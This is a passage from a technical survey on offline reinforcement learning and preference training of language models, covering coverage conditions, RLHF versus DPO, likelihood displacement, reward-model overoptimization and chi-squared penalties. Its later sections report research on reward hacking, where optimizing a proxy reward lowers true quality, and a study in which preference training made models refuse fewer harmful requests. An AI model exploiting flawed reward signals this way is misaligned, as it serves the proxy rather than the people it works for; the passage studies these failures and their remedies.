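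Selection can still work when the value estimates are too high, as long as they rank the policies correctly. Rhee cites a 2021 study by Tang and Wiens in which FQE's ranking of policies had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, while the ranking by the value functions from training had a correlation below 0.3. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trained policies for holding buses at stops, found a correlation of 0.67 when it ranked policies by the value functions from training. A hospital cannot calculate this correlation for its own problem without knowing the policies' true values.

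FQE also has settings of its own. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that researchers usually tune such evaluators with new trials, and proposes a method that tunes from the dataset alone. In its simulated tasks, online tuning needed many trials to find good settings reliably. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses how to choose among evaluators. Published benchmark scores can make tuning look easier than it is, because some researchers chose settings using trials they did not report. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses earlier work on this practice.

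Choosing by a lower confidence bound reduces the bias but does not remove it. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained 200 models and kept the one with the highest lower bound on its test data. The model's estimated return was 1.29 higher than the clinicians' on that test data, but only 0.39 higher on data from outside the original dataset. The drop is probably due partly to selection among 200 models and partly to differences between the patients, but the results don't separate the two. Both figures are FQE estimates, since the model treated no patients.

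The best setting can also depend on what happens after training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selected optimistic and pessimistic policies for simulated robots before revealing the task they would face, then let each policy keep learning online. Pessimistic policies could do better when the task resembled the data, and optimistic policies could do better when the task was new.

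## What does coverage mean for a language model trained on fixed preferences?

Language models assign an explicit probability to every possible text, so a developer who has both the model that wrote the stored responses and the newly trained model can calculate the density ratio of any response exactly. A hospital, by contrast, first has to estimate how its doctors choose treatments. The ratios for language models are enormous. Preference data also indicate only which of two responses is better, so they have to cover differences between responses.

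### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training usually starts from a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers, called the reference policy, π_ref. For each prompt x, the developers draw two responses from π_ref or another model, and a person or an AI system picks the better one. The dataset is a list of prompts, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

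The *Bradley-Terry model* links these choices to a hidden reward r(x, y):

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The model rules out circular preferences, although people do have them. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, note this problem and report that reward models fitted in this way predict only about 70% of choices correctly.

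In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model r̂, choosing the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. They then train the policy to maximise

E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. During this stage, the policy keeps generating new responses, which the reward model scores. These are on-policy data, but they contain no new human judgements. All the information about what people prefer still comes from the fixed dataset.

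This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 1 in reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The second term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Every policy therefore has an implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), and DPO fits that reward to the comparisons by minimising the average of

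−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

This is much cheaper than RLHF because the policy does not have to generate anything during training.

### Coverage of whole responses

People judge complete responses, so the natural density ratio is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for the whole response. This is the product of the ratios for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose training makes each token of a 200-token response 1.1 times as likely, for example by raising its probability from 50% to 55%. The whole response becomes 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as likely. If the new model gives this response once in 100 attempts, the reference policy gives it once in 19 billion. To keep the ratio below 1,000, the average factor per token would have to be below 1.035.

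Measurements on real models suggest even larger numbers. Ye and colleagues considered using Google's Gemma-7B-it to generate training data for the smaller Gemma-2B-it. Over 15,000 prompts, the average KL divergence between the two models was 456.4 nats, whose exponential is about 10¹⁹⁸. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues in which the average density ratio during RLHF exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Ye and colleagues conclude that the coverage coefficient probably becomes extremely large in realistic cases, and that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough to learn the optimal policy.

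However, the Gemma figure compares two particular models, and the best policy for the smaller one could be much closer to the data than that model is now. Much of the divergence may also come from wording. If responses averaged 400 tokens, 456 nats would be a factor of about 3 per token, which two models could reach by phrasing the same advice differently. Two answers that differ by a comma count as unrelated in a density ratio, but a reward model usually scores them similarly. In the same paper, offline DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on a standard chat test from 4.6% to 9.3%, so fixed preference data can be useful even if they do not identify the best policy.

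### What the comparisons have to cover

Even with a simple reward model, a dataset can contain any number of comparisons and still lack the important one. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* with an example of four responses, which we can think of as answers to a patient. Each answer is either polite or blunt, and either recommends a harmful drug or does not. Recommending the drug lowers the reward by 1 and politeness raises it by 0.1, so the best answer is the polite one that does not recommend the drug.

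All but one of the records compare the polite and blunt versions of the answer that recommends the drug. The last record compares two blunt answers, one that recommends the drug and one that does not. Under the Bradley-Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the person making this comparison prefers the answer with the drug. If so, the fitted reward model assigns a higher reward to recommending the drug, and a policy that maximises the reward recommends it. Adding a million more comparisons of politeness would not change this.

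Zhu and colleagues' method applies the version-space pessimism described earlier to reward functions. Because comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward, the method scores policies relative to a reference point v in the space of features. For a linear reward with d features, the loss against a comparator policy is at most of the order of

√( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) × √( (φ̄ − v)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ (φ̄ − v) ),

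where φ̄ is again the comparator's average feature vector. Σ_D now measures how much the *differences* between paired responses vary in each direction. If v is the blunt answer without the drug, the best answer differs from it only in politeness, which the data measure very well. The loss then shrinks as 1/√n.

The choice of v matters as much as the choice of baseline did for relative pessimism. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which in this example belongs to the blunt answer that recommends the drug. With this v, leaving out the drug looks risky because only one comparison supports the omission. With enough records on politeness, the pessimistic method would choose the polite answer that recommends the drug. The theorem still holds, but the best answer's coefficient grows as fast as the rest of the bound shrinks, so the guarantee is useless.

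Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the pessimistic guarantee to reward functions that need not be linear. Let e(y) be the amount by which a candidate reward function underrates response y. Their coefficient is the maximum, over all candidates, of

( E_comparator[e] − E_reference[e] ) / √( E_data[(e(y₁) − e(y₂))²] ).

The coverage coefficient measures how wrong a candidate function can be about the comparator when it fits the recorded comparisons well. If the candidates include every possible function, the coefficient is at worst the square root of the maximum density ratio for whole responses. It can be much smaller if the set of candidates is restricted.

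*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how shared features help. Responses A, B and C have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data compare only A and B. Because the reward is linear in these features, it changes by the same amount from B to C as from A to B. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 5.5, C must be worth 10. C never appears in the data, so its density ratio is infinite, but its coefficient relative to B is 1. (The printed example has the two reward weights in the wrong order, which would make A the best response.) As with the drug doses earlier, this inference is only as reliable as the assumption of linearity.

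The bound of Zhan and colleagues also depends on how informative the choices are. When one response wins 99% of the time, it is hard to tell whether its reward advantage is 5 or 6. For the same permitted loss, raising the maximum reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by about 870.

Measuring coverage token by token avoids the huge ratios for whole responses, but Zhan and colleagues prove that it is not enough in general, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. Suppose every recorded answer has one cautious sentence and one confident sentence, with the two orders equally common. Half the sentences at each position are then cautious, so an answer with two cautious sentences has a coefficient of only 2 per step. But if caution is equally valuable in both positions, every recorded answer has the same total reward, and people choose between them at random.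 The same happens if caution is equally harmful in both positions. We therefore cannot tell from any number of these comparisons whether caution is valuable or harmful, though we could from separate scores for each sentence.

Neither guarantee applies directly to a large language model. Zhu and colleagues' main result assumes linear rewards, and their extension to nonlinear rewards leaves an error that does not vanish with more data. Zhan and colleagues' method requires finding the best policy under the worst reward function, which they describe as computationally hard in general. Both guarantees also assume that a single reward explains people's choices. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, data covering only a single policy is not enough for any method.

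### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

RLHF and DPO start from the same objective and can use the same dataset, so early work treated them as equivalent. Song and colleagues prove that the two methods need different coverage, and that DPO needs all-policy coverage, which the paper calls *global coverage*. The possible responses form a tree like the one in the section on coverage, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the largest density ratio for 200-token responses is more than 10⁹³⁹.

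The counterexample has three responses, of which the reference policy produces only A and B. DPO fits its implied reward on those two. If β = 0.1 and the implied reward is 0.01 too low for both, the policy gives A and B only e^(−0.01/0.1), or about 90%, of the probability they should have, and the remaining 10% goes to C. With an error of 0.1, C would get 63%. Nothing is known about C, so it could be a terrible response.

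A real language model would give C a tiny probability instead of zero, but this hardly helps. If π_ref gives C one time in a billion, C's implied reward in the first case is about 1.8, and a dataset of ordinary size will contain no example of C that could correct it. The theorem proves that such a policy can satisfy DPO's requirements, though training may not find it.

RLHF restricts this failure because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the policy begins to produce C, C appears in the samples and the penalty rises. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The trained policy must do at least as well on the objective as π_ref, whose penalty is zero, so

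β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] ≤ 2R.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 20 nats, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance. Song and colleagues call this *local coverage*. The exact solution also implies that no response can become more than e^(2R/β), or about 485 million, times as likely. This is a weak limit, as the next section explains. The argument depends on bounded scores. If the reward model could give C an arbitrarily high score, RLHF would fail in the same way, but developers commonly clip or normalise the scores.

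Song and colleagues' remedy is *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (HyPO), which trains on the stored comparisons with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses from the current policy. These responses need no labels. The table shows results for summarising online posts with two small models. GPT-4 judged the win rates, and the KL divergence from π_ref is in nats.

| Model size | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
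|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

On a chat test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the win rate adjusted for response length was 26.0% before preference training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. HyPO still did worse than full RLHF at summarising, so the missing KL penalty explains only part of DPO's disadvantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better. HyPO's policies are also far from the reference policy by the standards of the harm bounds. At a KL divergence of 49 nats, the KL bound allows any probability for a harm whose probability under π_ref is at least one in 10²¹.

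### When both responses lose probability

The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not on how high they are. Suppose training lowers the preferred response from 40% to 4% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.1%. The preferred response goes from 4 times as likely as the rejected one to 40 times, so the loss falls. But nearly 96% of the probability now belongs to responses outside the pair, up from 50%. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred responses' average log probability *likelihood displacement*.

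Training a language model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and words such as "No" and "Never" became more likely. These figures are averages over ten runs, each with a different prompt, taken at the point in training where the preferred answer's probability was lowest.

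Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the model represents words. It scores each possible next word by multiplying a vector for that word with a vector h for the text so far. The training moves h in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose the first coordinate represents negation and the second how ordinary a word is, with "No" at (1, 0.2), "Never" at (1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" at (−1, 0.2). The difference is then (−0.2, 0.7), and adding it to h changes the score of "Never" by −0.59, "No" by −0.06 and "Yes" by +0.34. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but because "Never" is the stronger negation, training also moves the model away from negation. The dataset contains no comparison with "Yes" that could prevent this.

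Razin and colleagues analyse this process under the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each text's vector freely. They derive a score for how similar the model's internal representations of two responses are, and predict that pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. To test this, they trained models on groups of 512 comparisons with different scores. The groups' ranking by score matched their ranking by displacement exactly. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, did not predict displacement.

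Displacement can also be what the developer wants. In Song and colleagues' linear example, the best response, C, is missing from the data, so a correct policy has to lower the probability of both recorded responses. With β = 1, the probability of C rises from 33% to 99%. In a simulation with 100 responses that shared 16 features, DPO and RLHF also raised the probability of the best response, which was again missing from the data. But when the researchers treated 500 responses as unrelated and collected comparisons among only half of them, DPO still raised the average probability of the other half, without any evidence that those responses were good. Whether displacement helps therefore depends on whether the model's features generalise correctly to responses outside the data.

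Preference training on a model's own responses may make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training is meant to do the opposite. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse such requests more often. They drew two responses per request from the model being trained and marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

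These responses came from the model being trained, so using data from a different model cannot explain the failure. The problem resembles the one with the polite and blunt answers, because most of the comparisons were about which refusal was better and relatively few were about whether to refuse. Razin and colleagues found the same drop when they trained only on pairs in which both responses complied.

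They compared three remedies, all of which prevented the drop:

- **Filtering.** Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates well above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rates fell again.
- **An added imitation term.** This term rewards the model for keeping the preferred responses likely. It raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
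- **More distinct pairs.** Using responses from a varied set of models, with human labels, made the preferred responses more likely, as intended.

Filtering works with a fixed dataset, but it discards at least 85% of the comparisons here. The third remedy requires responses that the developer may not have, and if new ones must be collected, the training is no longer purely offline. An imitation term is easy to add, but Huang and colleagues prove in a 2025 revision of their paper that a closely related method has no single-policy guarantee in general. Earlier proofs assumed a convexity condition that large language models do not satisfy.

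## Does a KL penalty keep a fine-tuned model within its data?

Developers add a KL penalty to keep a fine-tuned model to responses that its reward model can score accurately. If the penalty works, responses with higher scores should be better. In practice, *overoptimization* is common, meaning that the true quality of the responses falls while the learned reward model's score keeps rising.

### Measurements of overoptimization

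Tracking true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, and tracked the gold score as they optimized GPT-3 policies against each smaller model.

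The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data, the curves were

best-of-N sampling: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

Under the first formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and under the second at 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

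Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also reached its peak gold score at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N sampling did, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

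DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts. They used seven penalty strengths and three losses: DPO's own, a squared loss called IPO and a hinge loss called SLiC. Win rates, judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models often performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

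For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward usefully predicted a model's win rate. For IPO, they were weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer with only the stored comparisons therefore can't use these measures to find where win rate peaks.

More preference data raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also derived a limit from a simple model in which the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

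σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

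In the experiments, the highest gold score for each dataset closely followed the predicted √(log M). The fit explained 97–99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. Growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to M or √M clearly fitted worse. The theory explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. The reward model in its proofs scores each response by its expected reward given the comparisons, so optimizing too hard against it doesn't improve the gold score but doesn't lower it either. The score would fall only if the reward model had worse errors.

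### How far can a response's probability rise?

If rewards are between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the formula in the previous section implies that fine-tuning with a KL penalty can make a rare response up to about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 times as likely, even if its estimated reward is wrong.

Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty of the same strength. In the best policy under this mixed penalty, the density ratio w = π/π_ref of each response satisfies

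w + log w = (r̂ − Z)/β,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For large w the logarithm hardly matters, so w grows in proportion to the reward and not exponentially. Huang and colleagues give a limit of about 1 + 1/β, which is 11 here, and solving the equation exactly gives 8.8.

A KL penalty with β = 0.46 could enforce the same limit of 8.8, but ordinary differences in quality would then have only a weak effect on the probabilities. If two equally common responses differ in reward by 0.1, this stronger KL penalty gives the better one a probability of 55%, while the mixed penalty, which restricts common responses less than rare ones, gives it 62%.

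This is what makes it a form of pessimism. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the data and C the average density ratio of a policy. The section on coverage showed that the policy's average reward can be overestimated by at most about ε√C. If the penalty is βC, the most that a policy can gain from such errors after paying it is

ε√C − βC ≤ ε²/(4β),

however large C becomes. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because C can be enormous while the KL divergence is close to zero.

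### A four-response example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible responses. Half the time, the reference policy gives an answer worth ½. It gives each of two rare answers, X and Y, with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. The rest of the time, it gives an answer worth 0. X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, but the learner considers two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the values of X and Y.

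With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither X nor Y appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and training may select the wrong one. No method could reliably find X in this case, but a method should still be able to match the decent answer, whose coverage coefficient is only 2.

With the wrong reward function and β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives Y 96% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.02. With the same reward function and β, the mixed penalty leads to the decent answer 99.5% of the time and an average reward of almost 0.5. The KL-penalised policy also makes every response in the dataset less likely than before, as in the likelihood displacement cases in the previous section.

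A developer who knew about the problem could raise β to about 0.145, which reduces the KL policy's loss against the decent answer to 0.03, though the mixed penalty can reach a loss of 0.003. The full proof therefore adds a second prompt, where one common answer is only slightly better than the others. A β large enough to be safe on the first prompt is too large for the policy to exploit the small advantage on the second. With such a β, Huang and colleagues' lower bound on the loss in this family of problems falls only from 0.006 for 1,000 comparisons to 0.003 for a million, while the guarantee for the mixed penalty improves by a factor of about 32.

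### Chi-squared preference optimization

The mixed penalty can be built into DPO by changing one line. *Chi-squared preference optimization*, or χPO, replaces DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), with

β [ π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) ]

and clips the difference between the two responses' implied rewards. Everything else stays the same.

With a well-chosen β, χPO's loss against a comparator policy with average density ratio C is at most of the order of

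V e^(2R) √( C log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where R is the maximum reward, V limits the differences between implied rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. This is a single-policy guarantee, and unlike the pessimistic methods in the previous section, χPO is practical for large language models.

The guarantee requires that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the stored responses come from the reference policy, and that the candidate policies include the best one under the mixed penalty. The ideal β depends on C, which is unknown in advance. Using a single β that works for every comparator replaces √C with C in the bound. The factor e^(2R) also makes the bound grow quickly with the maximum reward. With V = 2R, raising that maximum from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by about 220 million. C is the average ratio for whole responses, so the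 guarantee is weak for excellent policies that are far from the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts. The table shows win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
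| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, a standard DPO setup, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a badly chosen β, although it too got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. The same β restricts the policy much more in χPO than in DPO, and χPO's policies also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. The table therefore doesn't show how χPO would compare with DPO at a larger β. The results also cover only one task and a small model.

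### Why an added imitation term is not a general repair

Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss gives no single-policy guarantee in general. The four-response example shows why, for a term that keeps the reference policy's responses likely. The reference policy gives X and Y equally often, so this term is the same for the policy that favours X and the policy that favours Y. The comparisons contain neither response, so the DPO loss is also the same for both policies, and so is the combined loss.

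The convexity condition in the earlier proofs requires the set of reward functions to contain the average of any two of its members. In the example, the average function assigns ½ to both X and Y. It would have a lower combined loss than either original, and with 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, the resulting policy would give the decent answer 99.8% of the time. Without convexity, training may have to end at one of the extremes.

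### Heavy-tailed reward errors

So far, rewards have had a fixed range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers unbounded rewards, where the score is the true quality plus an error. A score is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference policy.

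For example, suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time for t = 1,000 raises its average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, giving them once in 100,000 attempts produces the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

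The average density ratio moves in the opposite direction. It is about 100,000 and 100 million for the two heavy-tailed policies, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out both. But this works only if the errors have finite variance. If the probability of an error exceeding t fell only as 1/t^1.5, the chi-squared divergence could also approach zero.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. Scores from the reward model Starling 7B were roughly normally distributed across 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future reward models may behave differently.

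If errors are light-tailed and also independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself is unbounded. Gao and colleagues' measurements did not show this, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality were not independent. They give an example in which true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and errors occur only in responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high scores then mostly selects large errors, and the average true quality never gets above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

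Developers can prevent heavy tails by clipping the scores to a fixed range. Huang and colleagues analyse this bounded case, in which the KL penalty still allows density ratios of up to e^(1/β) for a range of 1. Clipping can also distort the goal. For example, if a large loss and a huge loss are clipped to the same score, a trading system has no reason to avoid the huge one more.

### Rewards that are right only near the reference policy

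A reward can be wrong even when there is plenty of data. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study rewards that designers choose because they track the true goal under familiar behaviour. In their traffic simulator, higher average speed indicates shorter commutes when cars drive as people normally do. They call a reward a *correlated proxy* if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive under a base policy. They define *reward hacking* as occurring when optimizing this proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's.

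A short calculation shows how the chi-squared divergence limits this. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The true reward then equals ρ times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy and has standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can lower the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence without Huang and colleagues' factor of one half. So

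true gain ≥ ρ × (proxy gain) − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ).

With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 2, the true gain is at least 0.9 if the divergence is 4. If the divergence is 100, the lower bound is −2.6, which does not guarantee any improvement. A small KL divergence does not keep the divergence in this bound small, as in the example of the rare action in the section on coverage.

The divergence here is between occupancies. RLHF usually penalises differences in action probabilities, but in a long task, small changes in actions can lead to very different situations. For a model that gives one response per prompt, the two divergences are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. Penalising occupancy divergence gave a higher true reward in every environment, and chi-squared was generally less sensitive than KL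 to the strength of the penalty. They let the policies interact with the environment during training and trained a separate network to estimate the divergence, so a hospital with only fixed records could not use their method directly.

### When a KL penalty is enough

The negative results judge a policy by its true reward, J(π). The results in favour of KL use a different measure, the regularized objective

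J_β(π) = J(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and compare the learned policy with the best one under that objective. Closeness to the reference policy is then part of the goal, and no longer just a way to guard against errors.

This makes learning easier. Let e be the error of the reward model on each response. The learned policy falls short of the best regularized one by exactly

Var(e) / (2β),

where the variance is taken under a policy that lies between the two. The loss depends on the square of the error because both policies maximise smooth objectives, and a small mistake near a smooth maximum costs very little. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 and β is 0.1, the loss is 0.002. Since squared errors shrink as 1/n, so does the loss, whereas the usual guarantees for the true reward shrink only as 1/√n.

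*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) proves a result of this kind for games with several players, each with a reference policy and a KL penalty. The method fits the rewards by ordinary regression and finds an equilibrium of the fitted game, without subtracting a margin for uncertainty. The most that players could gain by changing strategy alone, measured by the regularized objective, shrinks as 1/n. Finding such an equilibrium can be computationally intractable, so the paper also gives a practical algorithm that finds a weaker kind of equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n.

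The guarantee still depends on coverage. The data must cover every case in which one player acts arbitrarily while the others follow their reference policies. This condition is easier to check than older ones, which involve an unknown equilibrium, but its coverage coefficient is at least as large as the number of actions available to a player. If each action is a 200-token response, that number is more than 10⁹³⁹. The bound also contains the factor e^(m/β) for m players, which is about 485 million for two players and β = 0.1.

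The same exponential explains why these results do not contradict Huang and colleagues. Even with unlimited data, a policy that is optimal for the regularized objective can fall short of a comparator π_c in true reward by as much as β KL(π_c ‖ π_ref). With β = 0.1 and a comparator 5 nats from the reference policy, the shortfall can be as large as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it requires a smaller β, but the reward model's errors are measured on data from the reference policy, and they can count up to e^(1/β) times as much under the learned policy. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises this factor from 22,026 to 485 million.

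A KL penalty is enough if a developer wants modest changes and can use a fairly large β, or if the data cover everything the policy might do. It gives no general guarantee that the policy will match the best one the data cover. Pessimism is meant to provide that guarantee.

### When do more samples hurt?

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged, and its maximum density ratio is N. Increasing N yields better responses, but it also selects more responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose the true quality of responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them correctly except that one response in 10,000 is worthless and gets the highest score. The average true quality of the selected response is 0.50 with one sample, 0.91 with 10 and 0.98 with 100. It falls to 0.90 with 1,000 samples and 0.37 with 10,000 because larger samples are more likely to include a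 worthless response.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a 2025 paper by Huang, Block and colleagues, examines coverage and optimality in this setting. Aouad and colleagues list it among the pessimistic methods that can reduce overoptimization. The chi-squared penalty suggests how pessimistic sampling can work. If the penalty is chi-squared alone, the best policy gives each response the density ratio

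w = max{ 0, (r̂ − λ)/β },

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A system can approximate this policy without any training. It draws a batch of responses, estimates λ from their scores, and keeps each response with a probability proportional to w until it has one to output.

In the example, β = 0.001 gives a maximum ratio of 45. The flawed response appears 0.4% of the time, and the average quality is 0.98, about as good as best-of-N at its peak. Drawing 10,000 responses instead of a few hundred only makes the estimate of λ more accurate. The ratio stays near 45, so the quality levels off, whereas best-of-N's quality would collapse with that many responses.

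The developer still has to choose β. At 0.00001, the flawed response would appear about 4% of the time. The right value depends on how common such flaws are, which the developer can't learn from a fixed set of comparisons that contains no examples of them.

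## Can further training or fresh samples supply missing coverage?

A penalty can keep a model near its data, but it cannot add good responses that the data lack. When a language model generates its own training responses, coverage depends on how likely it is to write good ones. Training changes that likelihood, so it can improve coverage or destroy it.

### Where a language model's coverage comes from

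During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how well the resulting base model π̂ covers the distribution of that text, π_D, by its *coverage profile*:

Cov_N = Pr[ π_D(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ], with y drawn from π_D.

The coverage profile is the share of responses in the training distribution that are at least N times rarer under the base model. If it is 5% for N = 100, then about 5% of the training distribution's responses will be hard to find in 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile determines, up to constants, how far best-of-N sampling can fall short.

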